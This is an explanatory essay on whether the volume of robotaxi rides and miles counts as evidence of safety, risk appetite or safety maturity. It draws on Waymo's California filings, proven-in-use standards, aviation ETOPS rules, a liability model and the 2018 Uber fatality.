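# Deployment volume as evidence of safety in autonomous systems

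## What deployment volume measures and what it is asked to show

Deployment volume is the amount of real-world use a system gets. Companies measure it in rides, miles, vehicles or cities for robotaxis (self-driving taxis), and in users, queries or tasks for chat assistants and other general-purpose AI. They report these figures in earnings calls and press releases, often next to a statement about safety. In a February 2026 interview about a new $16 billion investment, Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of Alphabet's self-driving company Waymo, said, "Consumers are adopting it, the safety case is being made" (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. People disagree about whether adoption belongs in that argument and, if it does, how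 much weight it can carry.

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a monthly record of about 51,000 a day, according to state filings (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nationally, the company passed 500,000 paid rides a week during 2026, ten times its figure for May 2024 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). It served 15 US cities by the end of October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo reports a total of 271.3 million miles through June 2026 that it calls "rider-only", meaning that no human driver was in the vehicle, whether or not a passenger was aboard. The total was 171 million at the end of 2025 (Oh), so Waymo’s cars drove more than a third of the distance in the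 following six months.

Other operators publish figures that are not directly comparable with these. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an account of Baidu's results, reports that the company's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had covered more than 390 million "autonomous" kilometres (about 242 million miles) by 31 October 2026, some 34 million of them in the third quarter. Autonomous kilometres can include those driven with a human ready to take the wheel. Baidu's count of 30 cities also includes London and Hong Kong, where it was still testing.

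Tesla's totals are even harder to interpret. On its July 2026 earnings call, it announced 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). About six weeks later the figure was 1 million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total included supervised driving. Amazon's Zoox is at an earlier stage. It launched its first paid rides in Las Vegas in August 2026 and was still carrying passengers free in San Francisco (Road to Autonomy, *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*).

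### How a driverless taxi service works

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 car steers and brakes by itself while a human driver constantly watches the road. A Level 4 car, such as a driverless robotaxi, does all the driving within a limited set of roads, places, speeds and weather conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. If it runs into trouble within that domain, it must bring itself to a safe stop without waiting for a human to take over. The domain can shrink as well as grow. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and let them back gradually from the end of July.

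A company usually begins on test tracks and then moves to public roads with a safety driver, a trained employee at the wheel who takes over when the software makes a mistake or seems about to. Each switch from automated to manual driving during this testing is called a disengagement. Later the company removes the safety driver, at first carrying only its own staff or invited riders, and finally opens the service to the paying public. Removing the safety driver changes the evidence most, because until then the crash-free miles are partly due to a human who catches some of the software's mistakes.

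Driverless cars still receive remote assistance, in which a person gives the car advice or authorisation, for instance on how to get past a blocked lane, while the car continues to drive itself. According to Hubbard, Waymo's California cars made 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. The safety record of driverless miles therefore reflects both the car and the organisation that supports it.

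In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles licenses the driving, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers, licenses the carrying of passengers. The CPUC traces this division to state statute. It issues permits under a pilot program, which includes Zoox, and a deployment program, which includes Waymo and requires more reporting. Tesla is in neither program and, as Road to Autonomy points out, runs its California rides under the kind of permit a limousine company holds, so it does not have to file the quarterly data that Waymo files. As a result, California's figures, the most detailed public record of robotaxi use in the country, in practice describe Waymo's service.

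### Rides, miles and collisions in one quarter

Different measures of deployment volume can move in opposite directions. In California in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's rides fell 3% from the previous quarter while its miles rose 18%.

Operators must sort the miles in their filings by what the car was doing. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, describes the categories: miles driven while the car repositions or waits for a request, miles on the way to a confirmed pick-up, and miles with a passenger aboard. From August 2023 to December 2025, about 54% of the miles Waymo's service drove in the state had a passenger aboard. Empty driving is normal in ride-hailing, and estimates of the empty share for Uber and Lyft exceed 40%. But in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's miles with no ride assigned rose by half, and the share of all its miles without a rider rose from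 41.1% to 47.9%.

Hubbard took the third-quarter numbers from Robotaxi Tracker, a site that compiles the CPUC's files. Readers can check the baseline quarter on Platform Aeronaut, which also republishes the filings. Its monthly totals for Waymo from April to June add up to 4.22 million rides and 28.1 million miles. These are minimums, since some companion filings redact their totals. The table compares the two quarters, with the split of miles and most of the collision rates calculated by dividing the published totals.

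| Waymo in California | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.22 million | 4.08 million | −3% |
| All miles | 28.1 million | 33.3 million | +18% |
| Miles with a rider aboard | 16.6 million | 17.3 million | +5% |
| Miles with no rider aboard | 11.6 million | 16.0 million | +38% |
| Reported collisions | 291 | 201 | −31% |
| Collisions per 100,000 rides | 6.9 | 4.9 | −29% |
| Collisions per million miles | 10.3 | 6.0 | −42% |
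| Collisions per million miles with a rider aboard | 17.6 | 11.6 | −34% |

Whether Waymo's service grew that quarter depends on the measure. Rides fell slightly, occupied miles rose slightly, and total miles rose a lot. Hubbard offers several possible reasons for the extra empty driving, including a fleet that grew ahead of demand and cars positioning themselves for new territory, but the data are not enough to tell which is right. Any of these could raise a company's mileage without adding customers.

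The collision figures improved on every measure, but the size of the improvement depends on the denominator. Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, and the right measure of it depends on whose harm is in question. Someone concerned with people on the street should divide by all miles, because an empty car can hit a pedestrian just as a full one can. The rate per ride is more useful to a passenger deciding whether to get in. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* classed 42% of the 26 collisions at the five worst spots in the last quarter of 2025 as pick-up or drop-off collisions. If that pattern is general (26 is a small number), part of the risk comes with each ride rather than each mile, and a surge of empty driving will lower the rate per mile even if the cars drive no more safely. The 29% fall in collisions per ride suggests that the improvement was real, but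 that the 42% fall per mile overstates it.

The CPUC counts any contact as a collision, however minor, so these 201 collisions are not a count of injuries. Waymo says that in 41% of the vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle collisions it reports to the federal government, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour.

Mileage can mislead in other ways. In September 2025 Waymo's cars drove 6.6 million miles in California, 3.7 million of them with a passenger. Our World in Data reported nearly five million miles for the same month because its chart counts the distance each passenger travelled, so two people who share a three-mile ride add six miles. The risk per mile also varies by city. In the benchmark Waymo uses, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

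Counts of vehicles and places are even looser measures of deployment. Waymo had at least 3,800 cars in September 2026, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), which relied on Bloomberg figures, but that count treats a car parked at a depot the same as one that works all day. On 14 August, the CPUC approved a much larger service area (Huneycutt, 2026). Waymo's next filing listed 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796, but redacted the number of trips in each. Hubbard interprets the larger number as a statement of intent.

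Deployment volume can be measured in many ways, so a company can usually find one that makes it look good. In October 2026, Elon Musk declared victory over Waymo after Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin in one week. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationally.

### Safety, safety maturity and risk appetite

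Even in the right unit, a volume figure could be evidence about safety, safety maturity or risk appetite. A system in use is safe if the harm it causes, in the conditions where it operates, stays below some acceptable level. Safety maturity is how well founded the expectation is that the system and the organisation running it will keep harm acceptably low in the next period of use. Risk appetite is how much expected harm an operator will accept in return for growth, revenue or learning.

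Suppose two companies buy identical cars, which cause one serious injury per 10 million miles. Company A drives 1 million miles a month and Company B drives 20 million. They are equally safe per mile, but A should expect one serious injury every ten months and B should expect two every month. B has accepted twenty times as much harm, which suggests a larger risk appetite, or at least a larger reward for the risk. Suppose also that A has run its cars for three years, investigates every near miss and tests each software update before release, while B took delivery last month and installs updates without checking them. A then has greater safety maturity on a twentieth of the monthly volume, because it has better grounds for expecting next month to go like the last one.

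An outsider who knew only the two mileages would rank B first, but could not tell whether B was safer, more mature, more willing to take risks, or just larger.

### Volume as evidence

What, then, may an outsider conclude from 51,000 rides a day? The number supports "safe" over "unsafe" only if such a volume is more probable when the system is safe than when it is not. How much more probable is the likelihood ratio:

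likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if the system is safe ÷ probability of the observation if it is unsafe

An invented example shows how deployment volume can serve as evidence of safety. Suppose a robotaxi service is "safe" if it causes fewer serious injuries per mile than human drivers do on the same roads, and that there are 100 safe ventures and 100 unsafe ones. Sixty of the safe ventures grow to 50,000 rides a day, and the rest run out of money or customers. Fifteen of the unsafe ventures reach that volume before a regulator, an insurer or public fear stops them. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.15 = 4, so an observer who learns that a venture has reached 50,000 rides a day multiplies their prior odds that it is safe by 4. Someone who thought safe and unsafe equally likely moves to odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that the venture is safe. Someone who started at odds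 of 1 to 4 moves only to even odds.

Suppose the checks are weaker, so that fifty of the unsafe ventures reach 50,000 rides a day. The ratio drops to 0.60 ÷ 0.50 = 1.2, and the observer who began at even odds ends at about 55%. The ride count is the same in both cases, but it doesn't measure the chance that somebody would have stopped a bad service, which is what changed. At a ratio of 1, even a very large ride count would be no evidence of safety.

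Much of what changes deployment volume has little to do with whether the cars are safe. Heavy funding, for example, would help even an unsafe service grow, at least for a while. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, as Hong reported, and in October Waymo closed a $5 billion loan to pay for expansion. Volume can also fall without the cars becoming less safe. Waymo's California rides dropped by a third from May to June 2025 in Platform Aeronaut's monthly totals, because the company had suspended service in Los Angeles during civil unrest.

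Companies often report volume together with a record of harm, which can be far better evidence than volume alone if the volume is large enough for the harm in question. Tesla's 380,000 miles were too few for serious injuries. According to Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles in the cities where Waymo operates. At that rate, 380,000 miles would bring 0.08 such crashes on average. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have about a 92% chance of having none, compared with 100% for a fleet that never caused or suffered such a crash. The likelihood ratio is less than 1.1, so a clean record over that distance hardly distinguishes a perfect driver from an ordinary one.

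People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to put into it, and they hold four main positions. Some think large-scale operation does show a system to be safe, because a dangerous service would visibly hurt people and someone would shut it down. Others treat volume as a sign of the operator's risk appetite, since every added ride adds some expected harm and the operator has chosen to run it. A third, more statistical view is that only crash rates against a matched human benchmark count, and volume merely supplies the denominator. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the US road-safety institute IIHS, gives one such comparison, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. Many safety engineers think safety must instead be argued from engineering evidence about the system, its hazards and the organisation behind it, with the driving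 record as a check on the argument.

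## The view that large-scale operation shows a system is safe

People who hold this view infer that a service must be reasonably safe from the fact that it runs at scale every day. Executives and investors tend to put the point commercially. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), which announced its $16 billion investment round, says, "We are no longer proving a concept; we are scaling a commercial reality." Sequoia, one of the venture capital firms that led the round, stressed in *Partnering with Waymo to Reshape how the World Moves* that Waymo's rides were not tests or demonstrations, since people relied on them to get to work and visit family.

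Waymo also makes an engineering version of the argument. Counting simulation, its software has done as much driving as a person would in hundreds of lifetimes. At that scale, pedestrians regularly step out from behind parked cars and other drivers run red lights. Waymo argues that if the software could not handle these events, its crash rate would not be so far below that of human drivers.

The reasoning is much older than robotaxis. Andy Loebl, who worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission from 2008 to 2010, had to assess a company's proposal to put its software into new power reactors. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls the company's case that the software had run for four or five decades without a failure.

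The last step of Waymo's version relies on a crash rate. Waymo does not treat even that rate as proof that its cars are "safe enough", and says it makes that judgement before each software release. This view's distinctive claim is that continued operation at high volume is informative by itself, even to someone who has never seen the crash data.

### The survival argument

The claim assumes that an unsafe fleet driving many miles will visibly injure people, and that visible injuries lead to lawsuits, recalls and lost permits. If both assumptions are true, a fleet that keeps driving many miles is probably not very unsafe.

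The arithmetic supports this view for a fleet of Waymo's size. In June, Waymo (2026) reported that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. Its human benchmark is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet no better than human drivers would have 0.84 such crashes a week, or about 44 a year. A fleet ten times worse would have more than one a day, and it is hard to imagine a city tolerating that for long.

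A fleet that has driven only 800,000 miles in total would average about 0.2 serious-injury crashes at the human rate and about 1.7 at ten times that rate. Even at the higher rate, it would have a 19% chance of having none. Its continued operation shows little about its safety, because it has hardly had time to do anything that would get it shut down.

The strength of the argument also depends on how often a crash leads to a shutdown. Suppose each serious-injury crash independently has the same small chance, p, of ending the service. The probability that the service survives is then e^(−pN), where N is the expected number of such crashes. The table shows this probability for one year at 4 million miles a week and for the small fleet's whole history. The values of p, 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000, are invented.

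| Fleet | Serious-injury crash rate | Expected crashes | Chance of survival if 1 crash in 50 ends the service | Chance of survival if 1 in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 million miles | Waymo's reported rate (0.01 per million miles) | 2 | 96% | 99.8% |
| 208 million miles | Human rate (0.21) | 44 | 42% | 96% |
| 208 million miles | Ten times the human rate (2.1) | 437 | 0.02% | 65% |
| 800,000 miles | Human rate | 0.2 | 99.7% | Almost 100% |
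| 800,000 miles | Ten times the human rate | 1.7 | 97% | 99.8% |

If 1 crash in 50 ends a service, a fleet with Waymo's reported crash rate is about 6,000 times as likely to survive a year as one that crashes ten times as often as human drivers. Surviving the year is therefore overwhelming evidence against a crash rate that high. But it is weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, because a fleet at Waymo's rate is only 2.3 times as likely to survive as one at the human rate. And if only 1 crash in 1,000 ends a service, even the fleet with ten times the human crash rate has about a two-in-three chance of surviving the year.

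The model is crude. Anger over crashes probably accumulates, in which case a fleet with 437 serious crashes would have worse prospects than the table suggests. Still, the pattern should hold under most reasonable assumptions. Survival at high volume can rule out a very dangerous system, but it is much less useful for distinguishing a good system from a mediocre one.

Passengers' enthusiasm adds little evidence of safety, because serious-injury crashes are rare per ride even in a fleet much more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo's rides in California average about 4.2 miles with a rider aboard. At the human crash rate, a ride of that length has a serious-injury crash about once in 1.1 million rides, and at ten times that rate, about once in 110,000. Someone who took one ride every day for ten years at the higher rate would have about a 97% chance of never being in such a crash. Riders can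 judge comfort, price and waiting time from their own experience, but to judge the risk of serious injury they depend on the same public reports as everyone else.

### Whether harm is noticed, attributed and punished

Serious injuries in robotaxi crashes in the United States are unlikely to go unnoticed. Under the federal Standing General Order, companies must report any crash in which an airbag deploys or someone alleges an injury. The cars' sensors record the collision, and outsiders review the results. According to The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, the publication Understanding AI regularly checks how Waymo classifies its crashes and has occasionally found errors.

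Dangerous driving that hurts no one is easier to overlook. In January 2026 federal investigators opened an inquiry into Waymo cars that had driven improperly near stopped school buses in Austin. A car that passes a stopped school bus will usually hit nobody, because most of the time no child is crossing. A fleet could repeat the mistake many times before the first injury, and until then its continued operation would look the same as that of a fleet that always stopped. Catching such behaviour, as investigators did in Austin, requires examining how the cars drive.

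It is harder to determine whether an autonomous system caused a death than to detect that a crash occurred. The Argument describes two fatal crashes in which a Waymo was present. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including a Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then struck and killed the rider. According to the article, it was not clear in either case that the Waymo had anything to do with the death.

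People can also make the opposite error. If a robotaxi brakes for no good reason and the car behind hits it, they will usually blame the driver behind. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of the roughly 183 injury crashes in Waymo's data to June 2026, and are the crash type in which Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest, at 48%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and publishes no fault findings, so its figures include any such cases without identifying them. But a court or regulator deciding whether to act will want to know who caused the crash.

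The argument's weakest assumption is that an unsafe operator would be punished. In early 2026 Waymo was under investigation both for the school-bus episodes and for striking a child near a school in Santa Monica, at about 6 miles per hour after braking from 17. In the same weeks it raised $16 billion and announced plans for 20 more cities. Claims Journal reported that Waymo's co-chief executive told Bloomberg Television that a software release had already addressed the school-bus problem, but not completely, because each encounter with a bus is different. Regulators may have been right to let the service grow while they investigated, but growth that continues during an investigation is poor evidence that the investigators will find nothing wrong.

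Punishment also does not closely track the injury rate. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, effectively ended its service after a single crash with a pedestrian. The Argument notes that Cruise had also lied to regulators about the crash. A company that had been candid about the same crash might have survived it.

Human driving is the hardest case for the survival argument. No driving system has ever operated at a larger scale, and Sequoia puts the worldwide toll of road traffic at 1.19 million deaths a year. Societies punish individual drivers but have never banned driving, because people depend on it and are used to the harm. A robotaxi operator is easier to shut down than human driving, but that could change as cities come to rely on the service. The survival argument would then grow weaker even as the number of rides increased.

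### What engineers ask of a service record

The survival argument also assumes that the system and its operating conditions stay the same. If the software, the roads or the operator's habits change, some of the record comes from a system or conditions that no longer exist. Engineers in other industries have long had to decide when past service may count as evidence of safety, and their rules address such changes directly.

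IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, and ISO 26262 is its counterpart for road vehicles. Both normally require a company to follow a prescribed development process. They also offer an alternative called "proven in use", for a component that the company did not develop in that way but that has a long service history. An engineer at the chipmaker behind Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* sets out the calculation:

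required hours = target mean time to failure × χ²(confidence level, 2f + 2) ÷ 2

Here f is the number of failures in service, and χ² is a value from the standard table of the chi-squared distribution with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom. For a target of at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, with no failures in service and 95% confidence, χ² is 5.991 and the component needs about 30 million hours of service. IEC 61508 also lists a 99% level, which raises the figure to 46 million. ISO 26262 uses 70% confidence, which lowers it to 12 million. One failure at 95% confidence would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

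If Waymo's cars average 15 miles per hour (an assumption), their 271.3 million rider-only miles took about 18 million hours. That would meet the 70% requirement for this target but not the 95% one, and only if a single version of the system had done all the driving without a dangerous failure. Waymo's total, however, spans many software releases.

Accumulating operating hours is easier than showing that they apply to a new use. According to Omron, a maker of industrial controls, IEC 61508 requires the earlier conditions of use to be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close to them. Where they differ, the company making the claim has to add analysis and testing. The worked example in ISO's guidance (2012) likewise defines the candidate for the claim and analyses what has changed before turning to target values.

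Even small changes to a system can affect whether its past operation is evidence of safety. An essay on the website RVS-BI describes a hypothetical company that has to replace a chip with a newer one from the same manufacturer. To keep its claim about the old driver software, the company collects formal analysis and test data showing that the new chip behaves exactly like the old one on every instruction the software uses. A robotaxi company that retrains a neural network would struggle to produce comparable evidence.

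Engineers are uneasy about the method even for simple components. Analog Devices points out that the formula assumes a constant failure rate, whereas software fails when a particular combination of inputs reaches a mistake in the code. Such a fault may stay hidden for millions of hours and then appear every time that combination occurs. Some engineers therefore think that after any failure caused by a design mistake, the company should fix the mistake and start counting again from zero.

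Aviation offers a more encouraging precedent. For decades, twin-engine airliners had to stay within 60 minutes' flight of an airport in case an engine failed. In 1980 the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), J. Lynn Helms, said it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twin-engine planes fly long routes over water, according to the encyclopedia site EncycloReader. Five years later the FAA allowed 120 minutes, and Trans World Airlines flew a twin-engine Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris. By 1988 the limit could reach 180 minutes, according to Boeing's timeline (2018). These approvals are called ETOPS.

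Operating hours played a large part in the change. Under the FAA's *Appendix K*, the world fleet of a given combination of airliner and engine must build up at least 250,000 engine-hours. Some of those hours can come from another aircraft, but a significant share must come from the candidate aircraft. The FAA explained in the Federal Register (2003) that moving from 120 to 180 minutes normally took at least another year of reliable service at 120.

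But the hours alone were never enough. The fleet must also keep its rate of in-flight engine shutdowns below a limit, 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for 120-minute approval. A fleet at exactly that rate would have about 12 shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, which is enough to count. The limits stay in force after approval and tighten as routes get longer, to 0.02 per 1,000 hours in the rule text reproduced by CustomsMobile.

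The choice of event matters as much as the number of hours. Everyone feared the loss of both engines over the ocean, which is far too rare to measure in 250,000 hours. The shutdown of one engine is a precursor that is common enough to count, hard to miss and almost always harmless. Defense Daily calculated that, at the rate twin-engine fleets had reached by about 2000, an airline would see one shutdown in roughly 6,200 eight-hour flights. The closest equivalents for a robotaxi would be near misses and traffic violations such as the school-bus episodes, but the outcomes on Waymo's safety page do not include a count of these.

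The FAA also accepted substitutes for service hours. In 1994 it set special conditions under which Boeing's new 777 could receive 180-minute approval together with its first certification, before it had carried any paying passengers. Regulators have therefore treated a service record as one way among others to establish reliability, even where it has the longest history as a basis for approval.

### Learning by driving

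Sequoia also claims that "every mile driven makes the system safer." More driving exposes a fleet to more rare situations, engineers fix what goes wrong, and the next version is better than the last. This argument is in tension with the survival argument, which assumes that the system stays the same. The more a company improves its software, the less of its past record comes from the version now on the road.

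Driving more miles does expose a fleet to more rare situations. If a situation comes up once in 100 million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week will meet it about twice a year, while a fleet with 800,000 miles in total has less than a 1% chance of having met it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Srikanth Thirumalai, describes how the company uses this exposure. An AI system called the Critic reviews the millions of miles the cars drive each week, along with tens of billions in simulation, and picks out undesirable driving so that engineers can concentrate on the most complex cases.

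Additional road miles bring diminishing returns, though. Once engineers have dealt with situations that arise once every 100 million miles, the remaining ones may arise once every billion miles, or once in nearly five years at 4 million miles a week. Thirumalai concedes that it is "impossible to find every edge case on the road". Waymo therefore tests rare events in simulations where other traffic reacts to the car. If much of the improvement comes from simulation, road mileage is a poor measure of how much a company has learned.

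Supervised and driverless miles also provide different evidence. Waymo has called the plan to develop a driver-assistance system into full self-driving a "false summit", and *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) interprets this as a criticism of Tesla. When a human takes over before a mistake plays out, engineers have to guess what the car would have done next. Waymo has an obvious interest in this argument, since Tesla can draw on far more supervised driving.

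If each mile makes the system safer, Waymo's crash rate should have fallen as its mileage grew. The early evidence shows a large advantage over the human benchmark but little trend. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer injury crashes than that benchmark after 7.1 million miles. After 271.3 million miles, 38 times as many, Waymo reports an 82% reduction.

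Cumulative totals respond slowly to recent change because each new quarter is added to all earlier driving. Waymo's published percentages allow a rough estimate of the number of crashes up to each of two dates, and therefore of the number between them. The end-of-2025 figures come from an earlier version of Waymo's safety data page.

| Waymo crashes, with rate per million miles | Up to December 2025 | Up to June 2026 | Added in between |
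|---|---|---|---|
| Rider-only miles | 170.7 million | 271.3 million | 100.6 million |
| Any injury | 122 (0.71) | 183 (0.67) | 61 (0.61) |
| Any airbag deployed | 48 (0.28) | 80 (0.29) | 32 (0.32) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 (0.02) | 3 (0.01) | 0 |

Injury crashes became somewhat rarer per mile and airbag crashes somewhat more common, but both changes are small enough to be chance. Waymo recorded no new serious-injury crashes over 100.6 million miles, a distance in which human drivers would have had about 20. This suggests that its cars are much safer than human drivers on this measure, but it is weak evidence that they are getting safer. At Waymo's own earlier rate, only 1.8 such crashes would be expected over that distance, with a 17% chance of none. The recent count may also rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has obtained the police report.

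Some of the fall in injury crashes may reflect easier roads. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Waymo's injury-crash rate over all its driving to date fell from 0.77 to 0.67 per million miles between the two versions. Over the same period, the human benchmark there, which Waymo weights by where its cars drive, fell from 7.47 to 6.71. Waymo's rate therefore stayed about 90% below the benchmark. Changes in method also complicate longer comparisons. Waymo's (2025) release notes record revisions to both the data files and the outcomes displayed.

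Evidence from other companies is more limited. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides reported autonomous-vehicle incidents by the miles that all companies drove autonomously in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The rate declined slightly, but a decline of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274). The rate is also only approximate, because the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California.

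None of this disproves the learning argument, because a company that improves its software and then sends it to harder places could show a flat crash rate. During the first months of 2026, Waymo joined up its Bay Area service, added airport trips and reached enough miles in Atlanta for a statistical comparison there. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) draws the more modest conclusion that Waymo's advantage has not eroded as the service has grown. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that each additional mile has made the cars safer. They also come from a single operator that was already far safer than human drivers at 7 million miles, when its volume was still small.

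## The view that volume shows how much risk the operator accepts

An operator decides how many rides to offer by choosing how many cars to run, which areas to serve and how long to operate each day, and each choice changes how much harm it should expect to cause. People who hold the second view therefore infer that a company running 50,000 rides a day has judged the last few thousand to be worth the harm they may cause. That judgement depends on how safe the cars are, but also on the money or market position each ride brings, how much the operator must pay when someone gets hurt, and how fast rivals are growing.

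The survival argument depends on whether outsiders would stop an unsafe service. This view depends on whether the operator would hold itself back.

### A model of the choice

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the problem. An operator earns a margin of m dollars on each ride before paying for any harm. Each ride causes r dollars of expected harm, which is the chance of each kind of crash times its cost, added up over all kinds. The operator bears a share s of that harm through damages, insurance premiums and lost business, while victims and the public bear the rest. Expansion gets harder as the service grows, so running V rides a day costs an extra cV²/2 dollars a day.

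daily profit = mV − s·r·V − cV²/2

The operator keeps adding rides until the next one would bring no extra profit. That ride earns m, costs s·r in harm the operator must pay for, and adds cV to the cost of expansion. The most profitable volume is therefore:

V = (m − s·r) ÷ c

Suppose m = 5 and c = 0.0001. A safe operator causes $1 of expected harm per ride and pays for all of it (r = 1, s = 1), so it chooses 40,000 rides a day. A dangerous operator causes $10 of expected harm per ride but pays for only a tenth of it (r = 10, s = 0.1). It also pays $1 per ride, so it chooses the same number of rides. Both make $80,000 a day. The safe operator causes $40,000 of expected harm a day and the dangerous one causes $400,000, but an outsider could not use their ride counts or profits to tell which is safer.

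Liability law could separate them. The table shows the volume each would choose if both had to pay the same share of the harm.

| Share of harm the operator pays | Safe operator (r = 1), rides a day | Dangerous operator (r = 10), rides a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49,000 | 40,000 |
| 30% | 47,000 | 20,000 |
| 50% | 45,000 | 0 |
| 100% | 40,000 | 0 |

Once operators pay for half the harm, the dangerous operator cannot make money even on its first ride. A large volume would then be good evidence of safety, but it would be almost no evidence if operators paid for only 10% of the harm.

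A credible threat to the operating permit can have the same effect. Suppose each ride in the dangerous service from the earlier example, where both operators chose 40,000 rides, has a 1 in 25 million chance of causing a crash that costs the operator its permit. The safe service has a tenth of that risk, and the permit is worth $100 million to either company. The threat adds $4 a ride to the dangerous operator's expected costs and 40 cents to the safe one's, so the dangerous operator shuts down and the safe one runs 36,000 rides a day. But if the dangerous operator expects the regulator to revoke its permit after only one in ten such crashes, the threat adds just 40 cents a ride and it also runs 36,000 rides a day. The threat would also add only 40 cents if the dangerous operator's permit were worth $10 million, perhaps because the company was about to run out of cash. Economists call a firm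 "judgment-proof" when it has too little to lose for liability to deter it.

Competition also affects volume. If a competitor's growth makes each ride worth a dollar more, because customers tend to stay with the first app they try, both operators add 10,000 rides a day without changing their cars.

An outsider cannot calculate r from V without knowing the other three quantities, and m is particularly hard to know. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo loses far more than it takes in, so a ride's value to the company must come mostly from profits it hopes to make later.

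In the model, how much an operator cuts its volume after bad news about safety is better evidence of its risk appetite than the volume itself. Uber, Cruise and Tesla all received such news. An operator that learns its cars are more dangerous than it thought should cut its volume by s/c for each extra dollar of harm per ride. With the numbers above, an operator that pays for all the harm would drop 10,000 rides a day, while one that pays for a tenth would drop 1,000.

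### Uber, 2018

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, went from 1 million test miles in September 2017 to more than 3 million the following March, according to Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, which draws on New York Times reporting. The cars struggled to meet the company's goal of 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver. Waymo had reported more than 5,500 miles per intervention in California in 2017, and General Motors about 1,200.

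On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

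The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it delayed braking for one second in case the alarm was false. It still did not brake hard after that, because Uber allowed emergency braking only when it could prevent a crash entirely, and by then it could not. Uber relied on the safety driver to intervene in such cases, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When a British research centre recreated the crash on a test track, a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

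Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Safety drivers told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained them for it. The fleet had therefore already encountered the kind of situation in which Herzberg was killed, but the company had not changed the software in response. This counts against the claim that driving more makes a system safer.

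The clearest link between volume and risk was a staffing decision at Uber. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to log the software's behaviour. Uber then gave both jobs to one person and told the NTSB that this let it increase the number of test vehicles. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change doubled the miles from each pair of drivers. An Uber spokesperson said the second employee had been there to collect feedback, not to ensure safety. The NTSB concluded that the change had removed a layer of protection and given the remaining driver more to do.

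Uber had few ways to notice that this was going badly. Its self-driving unit had a technical system-safety team but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*. Managers could have watched video of the drivers but seldom did, and they still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018.

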